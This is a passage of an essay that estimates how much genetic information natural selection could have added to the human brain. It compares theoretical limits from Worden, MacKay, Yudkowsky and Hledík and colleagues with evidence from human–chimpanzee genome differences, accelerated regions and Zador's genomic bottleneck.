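Counting good bits exaggerates the early gains, because a random genome already has half of its bits right. After one round of selection, each position has about a 50.004 per cent chance of being right, instead of 50. Measured as a departure from randomness, the 4,000 extra good bits are only about half a bit of information across the whole genome, well within Worden's limit. But the information grows roughly with the square of the departure from 50 per cent. After ten generations it amounts to dozens of bits, although selection has halved the population only ten times. MacKay's conclusion therefore holds in his model over any longer period, even under a stricter definition of information than his own.

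### The dispute over additive fitness

Worden replied that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, and that MacKay's model cannot apply to any living species because its assumption of additive fitness is too unrealistic. How a protein folds is not the sum of separate contributions from the letters of its gene. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so the enzymes' contributions at least multiply rather than add. In a brain, cells of one type must connect only to certain other types, and a single wrong detail can make the circuit useless. Mutation must also produce good variants before selection can favour them, and bad variants far outnumber good ones.

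Worden supports this with the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only about one individual in a trillion would have the whole design by chance, so it must evolve in steps, say ten of four bits each, with each step raising fitness by 2 per cent. At each step the improvement begins in one individual out of 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten steps take 1,300 generations, which comes to 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sexual reproduction to speed up the spread of each step.

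The calculation is correct for ten steps that must happen one after another. But sexual reproduction allows improvements in many unrelated parts of the genome to spread at the same time, though it does not make any single one spread faster. Suppose that 1,000 variants, each with a 2 per cent fitness advantage and each starting in one individual out of 16, spread together through a population that mixes its genes freely. They would still take about 130 generations. By Worden's method of counting, the population would gain 4,000 bits in that time, or about 30 per generation.

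Whether a species could sustain this depends on whether each animal's chance of having offspring is absolute or relative to its competitors. MacKay objected that Worden's model assigns each genotype an absolute chance, when in nature animals often compete for a limited number of places. Worden dismisses this as a red herring. If the chances are absolute, the 1,000 variants are impossible, because an animal with all of them would need about 400 million times as many surviving offspring as an animal with none. If animals compete, they only need to differ from one another, and when each variant is in half the population, nearly all of them carry between 450 and 550 variants. An animal with 32 more than the average, which is two standard deviations, leaves not quite twice as many offspring as the average, a difference many species could sustain.

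Additivity is also a better approximation than Worden allows, at least for variation that already exists in a population. Epistasis means that the effect of one gene depends on others. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of monkeyflowers, found that most genetic variance remains additive even with epistasis, and that the additive part is largely enough to predict how a population responds to selection. In the simulations in *Family-based selection*, interactions between pairs of sites slowed the response, but after 100 generations the selected trait reached a similar value with or without them.

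*Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) applies a harsher test by changing MacKay's model so that no single bit is good or bad by itself. In its worked example, fitness is the number of neighbouring pairs of bits that match, either 00 or 11. The paper's equations imply that recombination wipes out each generation's progress as long as the two kinds of matching pair are equally common, since a child that takes one bit from a 00 parent and one from an 11 parent ends up with a mismatch. Once one kind becomes more common by chance, its lead grows, slowly at first, and progress resumes, so interactions of this sort delay the fast rate but do not prevent it.

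None of this shows that selection can assemble a new brain circuit at MacKay's rate. His model suits traits that many genes each raise or lower slightly, such as height or brain volume. It suits a circuit that is useless until a dozen parts are in place much less well, and Worden's slow succession of steps describes that case better. Content-specific wiring may be of either kind. A stronger connection between two existing areas could evolve gradually, but an intricate new mechanism might not.

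### Yudkowsky's bound on what a genome can maintain

Selection also has to repair the damage that mutation does, which suggests a limit on how much information a genome can hold, however long evolution has run. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate this limit in a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He started from the limit of about one bit per generation for mammals and combined it with the rule "one mutation, one death". A mutation that quickly kills its bearer disappears after one death. A milder one spreads to more individuals first, but in the long run it also causes about one death. Every letter of DNA that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it. Copying errors change about one letter in 100 million per generation, so one bit of selection could protect about 100 million letters. At two bits per letter,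 that is 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that the brain's core learning algorithms must in principle fit into 25 megabytes, although he wrote that experience adds complexity once the brain is built.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it did not give the expected result. Each pair had four children, genes mixed at random, and the fitter half of the population survived. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not the inverse. If that held generally, the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation in a notice added to the post, but kept the general belief that evolution has some speed limit.

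According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the error is to assume that each death removes only one mutation, when it can remove many. If individuals carry *M* harmful mutations on average, the number varies between individuals by about √*M*, and those that die mostly carry more than the average. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √*M*, so the population can withstand about √*M* new mutations per generation. With an error rate of one in 100 million, a limit set by the inverse square of that rate allows something like 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times more than the human genome contains.

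That figure assumes that selection removes exactly the least fit half every time, which never happens in nature, so we can infer little from it about real genomes. Because the bound fails, this argument cannot rule out that the human genome contains more than 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but the failure does not show that it does.

### A general limit for finite populations

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that covers populations with and without sex, and they explained why the older limits were so much lower. They begin with a definition that avoids the question of which bits are good. Imagine that a population could evolve many times over from the same start. Without selection, mutation and chance would lead to a wide range of outcomes. With selection, some outcomes become more likely than others.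 The information is the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log₂[ψ(*u*)/φ(*u*)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes *u*, ψ(*u*) is the probability of an outcome with selection, and φ(*u*) is its probability without. A letter that selection fixes completely still counts for two bits. If a position has two variants that would be equally likely without selection, and selection raises the probability of one to 90 per cent, *D* is 0.53 bits.

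The formula applies to the make-up of the whole population, the DNA of an individual drawn from it, and the individual's traits. The amount of information cannot increase from one level to the next. For example, information about a trait has to be in the DNA, but different DNA sequences can produce the same trait. A limit on the information in the population therefore also applies to the genetic information underlying the brain.

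To derive the limit, think of each new generation as the result of drawing parents from the old one. A sexual population of *N* individuals needs 2*N* draws. Without selection everyone is equally likely to be drawn, and with selection fitter individuals are likelier. The cost of selection, *C*, measures in bits how far a single draw departs from the neutral one:

*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*.

Here *x* is the frequency of a genotype, *w* is its expected number of offspring relative to the average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. If half the population leaves twice the average number of offspring and the other half leaves none, *C* is exactly one bit. When selection is weak, *C* is approximately *V*/(2 ln 2), where *V* is the variance in relative fitness. The departures add up over all the draws, and the information in the result cannot exceed the total departure that produced it. Hence

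information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*,

with *k* equal to 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 for asexual reproduction.

For a sexual population of 10,000 that loses its worse half in every generation, this gives 20,000 bits, where Worden's formula gives one. The fate of a single mutation shows why the results differ. In a population with 10,000 copies of a gene, a new mutation that has no effect has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually taking over. If selection makes its success certain, it supplies log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The most extreme method is to let only the one carrier reproduce, which uses 13.3 bits of selection to supply 13.3 bits of information. This is very wasteful, because selection determines the outcome of every draw of a parent, and together those draws establish only that this mutation took over.

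In a finite population, the frequencies of variants drift up and down by chance until one variant takes over. Weak selection only shifts the odds of which one does. Each mutation then adds very little information, but the cost of selection is even smaller, and Hledík and colleagues show that up to *N* bits can accumulate per unit of cost. Kimura and Worden had used deterministic models, which leave out chance. In those models, selection must cause the entire change in a variant's frequency, so the information gained can never exceed the cost.

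The same efficiency applies to keeping information once a population has it. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites with two variants each, and the better variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection had little effect on any single site, maintaining about 0.09 bits there, but it maintained 88 bits across all 1,000 sites. The cost of selection was only 0.0012 bits per generation. Strong selection at the same mutation rate would have maintained about a fiftieth as much information per unit of cost. Without recombination, the simulated populations kept less information at any given cost.

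Those 88 bits also show how much information in this sense can differ from the length of a design. Selection acted only on the number of better variants that an individual carried, which lies between 0 and 1,000 and can be written in ten bits. Selection had to supply 88 bits to hold that number at about two-thirds of the maximum, because a random genome would almost never come so high. Similarly, selection could have used a great deal of information to push brain volume or the length of childhood far from their earlier values, but an engineer would need only the new values to copy those changes.

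Conversely, a brain circuit could be long and intricate even though selection only picked it from a handful of accidental alternatives. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared evolution to a program that writes most of its own code at random, while a programmer sets only a limited number of bits. The finished code may depend on far more bits than the programmer chose. By the definition of Hledík and colleagues, such a circuit would contain few bits, since another run of evolution might have produced a different circuit that worked as well. The engineer would then need a circuit that works, but not necessarily the one that evolved.

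### A budget for two million years

Each limit can now be used as *r* in the formula *r* × *G*, where *G* is again 80,000 generations for two million years. The 2022 bound is calculated here for a population of 10,000, a common estimate of the effective size of the ancestral human population, with *k* = 2 and a variance in relative fitness of 0.1. The cost is 0.1/(2 ln 2), or 0.072 bits, so the bound is 2 × 10,000 × 0.072, or about 1,400 bits per generation. MacKay's rate depends on the size of the genome, which also caps the total. The table gives his rate for a genome of 100 million bits, the size that Worden uses, and for one of six billion bits, the amount that human DNA can store.

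| Assumed limit | Bits per generation | Most that 80,000 generations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's illustrative share for the brain | 0.1 | 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) |
| One bit for the whole organism | 1 | 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) |
| Hledík and colleagues, with the values above | about 1,400 | about 115 million bits (14 megabytes) |
| MacKay, genome of 100 million bits | 10,000 | 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes), the whole genome |
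| MacKay, genome of six billion bits | about 77,000 | 6 billion bits (750 megabytes), the whole genome |

The choice of limit affects the totals far more than the choice of dates. Counting from the split with chimpanzees would roughly triple the totals before any cap is applied, while replacing Worden's illustrative rate with the 2022 bound multiplies the total by more than 14,000.

Bostrom's premise holds at the low end, since ten kilobytes for all the changes in the human body and brain leaves very little room for inborn knowledge of grammar, faces or anything else. But the low limits depend on the assumption that chance has no effect, and in a population of 10,000 chance matters a great deal. If the limit is 14 megabytes, the short timescale no longer shows by itself that evolution added little. Worden's ceiling of 1.25 megabytes for everything inherited from earlier animals also fails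 at the higher rate. At 1,400 bits per generation, 100 million generations would allow more than 20 times what the human genome can store, so the limit would be the size of the genome rather than time.

The larger figures are upper limits on what selection could have added under ideal conditions, and the amount it actually added may be thousands of times smaller. After the simulated population of 40 individuals stabilized, the bound still allowed a gain of about a tenth of a bit per generation, but the actual gain was zero because all the selection went into removing new mutations. Most selection in human ancestors probably went into removing new mutations too.

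The assumed variance of 0.1 may be too high, because it has to come from inherited differences, and luck also affects how many children people have. Any strong selection would have been less efficient than the bound assumes, and a change in the environment can reverse the effects of earlier selection. Hledík and colleagues have the same reservation about their own example, in which a population of 10,000 gains 600 million bits, a tenth of the capacity of the human genome, in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this ever happened. The DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees offer a separate check on the total, since selection on the human line should have left traces there.

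## Genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees and their tested effects

Any genetic information that selection added on the human line must be in human DNA, and most of it should appear as a difference from the chimpanzee. Counting the differences is therefore a way to check the theoretical limits for the past two million years, which ranged from one kilobyte to 750 megabytes.

### What changed in the DNA

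Where researchers can line up the human and chimpanzee genomes letter by letter, about 99 per cent of the letters match. The other one per cent, out of three billion letters, amounts to about 30 million single-letter differences. About 15 million of these changes happened on the human line and the rest on the chimpanzee line.

Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost without gaps and compared them with one another and with the human genome. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species, and these stretches covered 5 to 15 times as many letters as the single-letter differences did. Part of this mismatch arises because repetitive DNA is hard to align, and some of the rest is DNA that can be described very briefly. For instance, about 4 per cent of the chimpanzee genome consists of caps near the ends of the chromosomes,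 in which a 32-letter sequence repeats over and over.

Yoo and colleagues also catalogued 1,140 inversions, stretches of more than 10,000 letters that run in opposite directions in different ape species. The human line acquired only about a fifth as many inversions as expected from its length, but it gained 41.9 million letters of duplicated DNA that other apes lack. The number of protein-coding genes hardly differs between apes, and of the 19,244 primate genes the team checked, only six were largely restricted to humans.

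Human and chimpanzee proteins differ less than a simple comparison suggests. In *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced*, Mier, Andrade-Navarro and Morett (2025) started with 122,490 positions at which the standard human and chimpanzee proteins have different amino acids. They removed every position where some living humans have the chimpanzee's amino acid, then those where another primate has the human one, and then those that probably came from faulty alignment. This left 6,210 human-specific amino acids in 4,475 proteins, concentrated in parts of the proteins that have no fixed shape. For the 1,301 positions that other primates conserve best, one of the two standard tools the team used found no biological process that the affected proteins had in common. There was no sign that selection had extensively changed a set of brain proteins.

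Geneticists have argued since the 1970s that humans and chimpanzees differ mainly in how strongly, when and where their genes are active. Song, Greenberg and colleagues write in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* that more than 80 per cent of adaptive changes in vertebrates lie outside the protein-coding sequences. A change in a regulatory sequence can affect a single tissue at a single stage of development, whereas a change in a protein affects every tissue that uses it. Yoo and colleagues think the emphasis on gene activity neglects duplications, which can create new genes as well as alter the amounts of old ones.

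### Why most differences have no effect

Through mutation and random drift alone, the share of letters that differ between two species should be about

2*uG* + 4*Nu*,

where *u* is the mutation rate per letter and generation, *G* is the number of generations since the split, and *N* is the effective size of the ancestral population (the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same amount of random drift). The first term counts mutations on the two lines since the split. The second counts differences that already existed among the common ancestors.

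The two terms come to 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, given a mutation rate of one in 100 million, 240,000 generations, and Yoo and colleagues' estimate of 198,000 for *N*. Neutral mutation could therefore account for all the single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees. But the calculation is too rough to rule out selection, since the total would look the same if selection had favoured 100,000 of the 30 million differences.

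### Two ways of finding the changes that mattered

A genetic change is more likely to have mattered if it happened in DNA that hardly changed in other animals. If a stretch of DNA has stayed nearly the same for a hundred million years, most mutations in it were probably harmful and selection removed them. A burst of changes in that stretch on the human lineage suggests that its function shifted. Stretches with this pattern are called human accelerated regions (HARs).

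Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, report about 3,000 known HARs, averaging 260 letters in length. About 96 per cent lie outside protein-coding DNA, and perhaps half are enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene, often a distant one. The number of HARs depends on the definition. Song and colleagues cite a combined list of 3,171, a list of 1,674 from a comparison based on new primate genomes, and a list of 312 from a comparison with 240 other mammals.

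HAR1 was the first HAR on the original list. *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* reports that HAR1 acquired 18 changes where the normal rate would have produced 0.27, although chimpanzees and chickens differ there by only two letters. HAR1 is active in the fetal neocortex at seven to nine weeks. But all 18 changes replaced an A or a T with a C or a G. A bias in DNA repair towards C and G produces this pattern without any benefit to the organism, so selection may not be responsible for all of the changes.

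The search for HARs can only find changes in conserved DNA, about 5 per cent of the genome. A second approach looks for the stretches that changed most on the human line, whether or not they were previously conserved. These are called human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs. Researchers found 1,581 HAQERs using earlier genomes, which had gaps, and Yoo and colleagues found 3,268 using complete ones.

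HARs mostly modify gene switches that humans share with other mammals, while HAQERs may include new ones. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* reports that the HAQERs accessible to the cell's machinery in developing human cortex arose from DNA that selection had not previously constrained. *Adaptive sequence divergence forged new neurodevelopmental enhancers in humans*, the study that defined HAQERs, found that some of them act as new enhancers in the developing cortex. It attributed the rapid change in HAQERs to high mutation rates combined with a burst of selection.

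The method of Yoo and colleagues does not correct for mutation rates, which is a reason for caution. A stretch of DNA that mutates easily will collect many changes even if none of them is useful. Duplicated DNA and simple repeats are both unstable, and HAQERs are about five times as common in the first and twice as common in the second as chance would predict. Song and colleagues add that the original study used the gorilla as its baseline, although 15 per cent of the human genome is closer to the gorilla's than to the chimpanzee's.

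### A rough conversion into bits

The candidate changes can be written as a list of edits to the ancestral genome. Each edit takes about 33 bits to describe, 31.5 to specify one of three billion positions and 1.6 to specify one of the three other letters. The information that selection supplied is a stricter measure, based on how far selection has narrowed the possibilities, and is at most two bits per letter.

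The calculation also needs the number of changes per region. The table assumes ten for each HAR, because three well-studied HARs have 4, 9 and 18 changes. It assumes 30 for each HAQER, because HAQERs are by definition the regions that changed most.

| Changes on the human line | Number | As a list of edits | At two bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3,171 HARs | 32,000 | 130 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes |
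| In 3,268 HAQERs | 98,000 | 400 kilobytes | 25 kilobytes |
| Human-specific amino acids | 6,210 | 26 kilobytes | 1.6 kilobytes |
| All of these candidates | 136,000 | 560 kilobytes | 34 kilobytes |
| All single-letter changes | 15 million | 62 megabytes | 3.8 megabytes |

Listing the edits in order of position would reduce the 560 kilobytes to about 300, because each position can be stored as the distance from the previous edit.

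On the stricter measure, the candidates hold at most 272,000 bits, or slightly more than one bit for each of the 220,000 to 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. Even if selection had favoured every candidate, the rate would only slightly exceed the old limit of one bit per generation, so the known candidates do not require the high rates that Hledík and colleagues showed to be possible.

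The changes in HARs almost certainly did not all add information relevant to cognition. Many are probably neutral, in regions where only one or two other changes mattered. Some seem to cancel out, since different changes in the same HAR can push a gene's activity in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues also mention one HAR that seems to affect the limbs and a cluster of others that probably affects sweat glands. On the stricter measure, a change in a HAR may add no information at all, because selection was already preserving most of those letters before the split, so a new letter replaced old information without increasing the total. HAQERs are more likely to contain a real addition.

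The count also leaves out deletions. Song and colleagues cite two studies that together found about 11,000 places where humans lost DNA that other species conserve. At 40 bits each, these would add about 55 kilobytes to the list of edits. A more serious omission is any useful change with no others nearby, since neither method would detect it. A letter can also become important without changing, if another change gives it a new role.

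Duplications add almost no information to the list. An instruction to copy a stretch of DNA has to specify where the stretch begins and ends and where the copy goes, which takes about 95 bits whether the stretch is a thousand letters long or a million. The roughly 100 gene duplications that Song and colleagues count in humans would take little more than a kilobyte.

### Duplicated genes that affect the cortex

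About ten of those 100 or so duplicated genes are active, are present in every human genome researchers have examined, and have no common variants that would cut the protein short. Several of them act in the developing brain.

ARHGAP11B is a partial copy of an older gene, and NOTCH2NL is a family of copies related to the gene NOTCH2. Both affect the production of neurons. NOTCH2NL strengthens a signal that keeps progenitors, the cells that give rise to neurons, dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, so the pool of progenitors grows and eventually produces more neurons. Song and colleagues say only that these genes may have contributed to the larger human brain, since nobody can rerun human evolution without them.

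The effect of SRGAP2C, another partial copy, appears later in development. In experiments, SRGAP2C and its relative SRGAP2B increased the density of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where most of its incoming synapses sit, and made the spines take longer to mature. Human neurons also take unusually long to mature, and these genes may be part of the reason.

ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL influence how many neurons there are, and SRGAP2C influences how many synapses each neuron forms and how long they take to form. None of these genes is known to specify which neurons connect to which. Their effects fit Bostrom's suggestion that a few basic parameters changed.

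Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, also finds from comparisons of whole brains that humans differ from other apes mostly in degree. The layers of the cortex are the same, the proportions of cell types within them do not differ between great apes, and researchers have not confirmed any type of neuron that exists only in humans. Human neurons branch more than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area that researchers have compared. To produce the extra eight billion cortical neurons, the human fetal brain must make about three million more per hour over about 112 days, which Lancaster attributes to more progenitors and a longer period of production. One additional round of division among the progenitors would double the number of neurons. Human brains could still be wired differently without new cell types, because the same types of neuron can connect in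 many patterns.

### Experiments on accelerated regions

Experimenters have replaced the animal version of a few HARs with the human one. HARE5 is an enhancer of Frizzled8, a gene for a receptor that receives growth signals. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025) put the human version into mice, which developed a significantly larger neocortex with more excitatory neurons. The progenitors first made more copies of themselves and later produced more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human enhancer's stronger activity to four changed DNA letters, which take about 130 bits to specify as a list of edits.

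The mice's cortical regions were also more functionally independent, meaning that activity in one region was less tied to activity in another. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to the anatomical changes. This agrees with the argument of Changeux and colleagues that a larger network becomes more modular without new instructions for each connection. Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, found that another human enhancer, HAR1984, also promotes neuron production.

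The evidence on HAR123 bears more directly on cognition. HAR123 is 442 letters long, and the human and chimpanzee versions differ by nine letters. Tan and colleagues deleted it from mice and compared 16 of these animals with 16 normal littermates. The mice without HAR123 moved, explored and recognised objects normally, and they learned the location of a target as well as their littermates. But in two separate tests, they failed to adjust when the experimenters moved the cue that led to the target. Tan and colleagues call this a defect in cognitive flexibility. The mice without HAR123 also had fewer neurons relative to glia, the brain's supporting cells, in parts of the hippocampus, although this result comes from only two or three animals of each kind.

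The experiment shows that mice need HAR123 to relearn, but not that the human changes to it improved relearning in humans. To test those changes, Tan and colleagues replaced the human version in human stem cells with the chimpanzee version. Both versions enabled the cells to form neural progenitors, with subtle differences. With the chimpanzee version, more cells remained at an earlier stage, and the proportion of neurons to glia was different. The human version was active in the forebrain of five of nine mouse embryos and the chimpanzee version in one of ten, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These results all concern how many cells develop and when. Flexible relearning is also a general ability, so even a large effect on it would not be evidence of content-specific wiring.

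Other researchers have tested many HARs at once with CRISPR, a technique for silencing or rewriting a chosen stretch of DNA. Gadye, in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, describes experiments led by Yin Shen at the University of California, San Francisco, on neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. The human neurons grew several neurites, the thin projections that become a neuron's connecting fibres, while the chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two. When the team put human HARs into chimpanzee neurons, the neurons grew more neurites. Marenco, Pozzolini and colleagues (2026), in *So Fragile, So Human*, add that Shen's team linked a variant in one HAR to higher activity of the gene SOCS2 and more neurite growth.

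More neurites allow more connections but do not determine what a neuron connects to. Neurons in a dish also lack the surroundings that guide growing fibres in a brain. Gadye's claim that HARs make up a big portion of the 1 per cent difference between the two genomes is wrong. All known HARs together contain about 820,000 letters, so even if every letter had changed, they would account for less than 3 per cent of the 30 million single-letter differences.

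Marenco and colleagues describe a study by Pal and coworkers of which genes the HARs control. The study used neural stem cells from humans and chimpanzees to map the contacts between genes and some 2,000 HARs and other enhancers that became more active in humans. About 70 per cent of the genes in contact with these regions were the same in both species. These shared genes were more likely than chance to have changed their activity in the human brain, while the genes contacted only in humans were not. This suggests that HARs mostly adjusted existing developmental programmes. Keough and coworkers propose instead that rearranged chromosomes brought HARs into contact with new genes, but Marenco and colleagues doubt that this happened often enough to be the general explanation.

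These experiments are better at detecting changes in growth than changes in inborn mental content. Researchers can easily measure cell counts, neurites and the size of a mouse's cortex, but an inborn circuit for some human subject matter might have no visible effect in a mouse or a dish. They have also tested only a small fraction of the candidate genetic differences in living animals, and they tend to choose those near genes already known to control growth. The results show that small genetic changes can enlarge the cortex and increase its connections, but they are only weak evidence that no other change added specific mental content.

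### Many variants of small effect

A single enhancer with a visible effect may also be a poor guide to how cognition evolved. Thousands of genetic variants, most with very small effects, influence cognitive differences between living people. If selection altered the brain mainly by acting weakly on thousands of scattered DNA letters, a search for clusters of changes would miss most of the changes that mattered. Simulations by Hledík and colleagues show that information can accumulate through weak selection of this kind.

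Ancient DNA provides some evidence that selection has acted on variants related to cognition. Song and colleagues describe an analysis of European history, using more than 10,000 ancient genomes, that identified 347 places in the genome where selection had acted over the past 10,000 years. Single variants related to cognition showed no strong selection, unlike those related to immunity. Taken together, however, variants that raise scores on measures of cognitive performance became more common, and variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder became rarer. The analysis covers only one part of the world and about 400 generations, and no one has shown that the same thing happened over the previous two million years.

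How much information this adds depends on how much selection changed each variant's odds. Suppose 10,000 variants would each have had even odds without selection, and selection changed those odds to 60 to 40. By the definition of Hledík and colleagues, each variant would contribute about 0.029 bits, or about 290 bits in all. If selection had instead made the outcome certain for every variant, each would contribute one bit, or 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) in all.

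For a megabyte, selection would have had to determine four million letters even at the maximum of two bits per letter. That is more than a quarter of all the single-letter changes on the human line, and weaker selection would need even more letters. The DNA does not rule this out, particularly since letters that stayed the same can become important, but most of the differences appear to be neutral, and in this case they would not be. Thinly spread information could easily total several times what the candidates in the table suggest, but it is much harder to see how it could reach the 14 megabytes that the theoretical limit allows.

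The effects of the scattered variants are also difficult to determine. In *The trait-specific timing of accelerated genomic change in the human lineage*, Kun, Sohail and Narasimhan (2025) identified genes near variants associated with dozens of traits in living people, then measured how much those genes overlapped with HARs. Genes associated with the area of the right primary visual cortex overlapped with HARs more than twice as much as expected. Genes associated with reaction time overlapped 50 per cent more than expected, but those associated with two other cognitive tests did not overlap significantly more than expected.

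The traits with an excess also included lung capacity, body mass and smoking, which suggests that the method detects genes with many functions. The result for the visual cortex disappeared when the team used only HARs active in the fetal brain. HAQERs showed no excess for any trait, as Kun and colleagues expected, because HAQERs rarely overlap with genes. Some researchers have, however, linked HAQERs to language ability. Even the positive results concern the size of a brain area and the speed of a response, neither of which measures inborn content.

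### When the variants arose

If brain-related variants had arisen in a recent burst, there would have been even less time to add information than the fossils suggest. Ilan Libedinsky and coworkers tried to date these variants by combining a catalogue of more than 60,000 trait-related variants with estimates of each variant's age. The estimated ages had two peaks, one about 1.1 million years ago and a higher one about 55,000 years ago. Variants associated with the neocortex were younger than those associated with other brain regions.

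The anthropologist John Hawks criticised this study in his blog post *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* He explains that a recent peak would appear even if the variants had no effect. New mutations arise in every generation and most soon disappear, so at any time most existing variants are young. Variants related to traits include a smaller proportion of young ones than variants in general do.

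Hawks gives two reasons for the shortage. Studies of living people have trouble detecting the effects of rare variants, which tend to be young, and selection removes harmful variants before they become old. The result for the neocortex rests on only 130 variants, and he thinks it may merely reflect stronger selection against harmful mutations there. In addition, nearly 80 per cent of the people in such studies have European ancestry. He finds the older peak more interesting because it shows that many variants have survived from ancestors who lived more than a million years ago. Neither peak shows how much the brain changed or in what direction. Hawks's objections are convincing, and the study gives no reason to shorten the timescale.

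Studies of this type can also only detect variants that still differ between people, so they would miss the changes that built an inborn circuit if every human has it. DNA from extinct relatives is more useful for dating those changes. Neanderthals and Denisovans, whose ancestors separated from those of modern humans between 300,000 and a million years ago, also had ARHGAP11B, and the burst of selection on HAQERs came before the split from Neanderthals. According to Hawks, very few genetic changes are both unique to living people and present in all of them. Most of whatever the human line added to the brain design that all people share was therefore probably in place before *Homo sapiens* became a separate lineage.

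## How much brain wiring a genome can specify

The limits on selection and the counts of DNA differences both concern what the human line added to the brain. The size of the genome limits how much information DNA can store about the whole brain, including what humans inherited from earlier animals. Most of the figures below therefore measure the length of a description, not the amount of selection behind it.

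### How much of the genome matters

Much of the genome's 750-megabyte capacity seems to be unused. To find the part that matters, geneticists look for "constrained" letters, meaning those that have stayed the same in many species. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes this approach.

According to *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, the first estimates put 5 to 6 per cent of the human genome under constraint. Later estimates are higher because they allow for turnover, in which a stretch of DNA becomes important in one group of animals and stops mattering in another. Comparisons of distant species miss such DNA. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* estimates 253 million letters, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent of the genome. *The landscape of fitness effects* finds 9.0 to 9.2 per cent for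 the DNA that does not code for proteins. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* gives the highest of these figures, based on a comparison of 240 mammals, with about 13 per cent under some degree of constraint and 3.5 per cent under strong constraint.

At two bits per letter, 8.2 per cent of the genome holds 63 megabytes and 13 per cent holds just under 100. These are upper estimates, because a constrained position may still work with two or three of the four letters. They also cover the whole body, and nobody can cleanly separate the brain's share because many genes that help build the brain also help build other organs.

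### The cost of listing every connection

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates how much DNA it would take to list the brain's connections one by one. If there are 10¹¹ neurons, naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, there are 10¹⁴ connections, so the list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and about seven million times the capacity of the 253 million constrained letters.

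The details of the calculation make little difference. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that specifying the wiring of the cortex alone requires at least 10¹⁵ bits. Even if each neuron could connect only to a million neighbours, identifying each connection would take 20 bits, and recording its strength would add a few more. A table with an entry for every possible pair of neurons would take 10²² bits, according to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), but nearly all of its entries would be zero.

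The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list all its wiring. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and genetically similar worms have largely the same wiring. A complete table of its possible connections would have 302², or about 91,000, entries at one bit each, and its genome of 100 million letters could hold that table about 2,000 times over. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, while the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. Even the genome of the marbled lungfish, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, would be thousands of times too small to list the connections of a human brain.

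Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A genome can't list the connections of a mammalian brain individually, but experience doesn't have to supply all the missing bits. Some come from chance, because random variation in gene activity makes the details of each brain unpredictable, and neither genes nor experience need to specify details that can vary without harm. Other bits would be needed only to list every connection separately, since a short rule can produce a long, regular pattern.

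Zador used the bottleneck to argue for more inborn structure. He holds that rules in the genome produce the wiring behind most animal behaviour, and that learning builds on this wiring. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. He thinks human infants also start with some inborn circuitry, such as circuitry for processing faces, and then learn which faces belong to whom.

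Zador agrees with Bostrom, though, about the last stage of human evolution. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so he suspects that reason and language are relatively easy to add to a brain with the right foundation, and that human intelligence may be a small step from a mouse's. He thinks this step added little information to the large amount already inherited.

### Wiring by rule

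The simplest wiring rule that Shuvaev and colleagues discuss is "connect to your four nearest neighbours". It produces a regular grid, and the rule is equally short whether the grid has a hundred neurons or a billion. If neurons come in two colours and connect only to neighbours of the other colour, a similarly short rule produces a more complicated network. Zador admits that a nervous system wired as a plain grid would probably not be very interesting.

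Matching molecules allow more specific circuits. Neurons carry molecules on their surfaces, and a growing fibre tends to form synapses with cells whose molecules bind to its own. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, use a model that expresses this as

*W* = *H*(*XOX*ᵀ).

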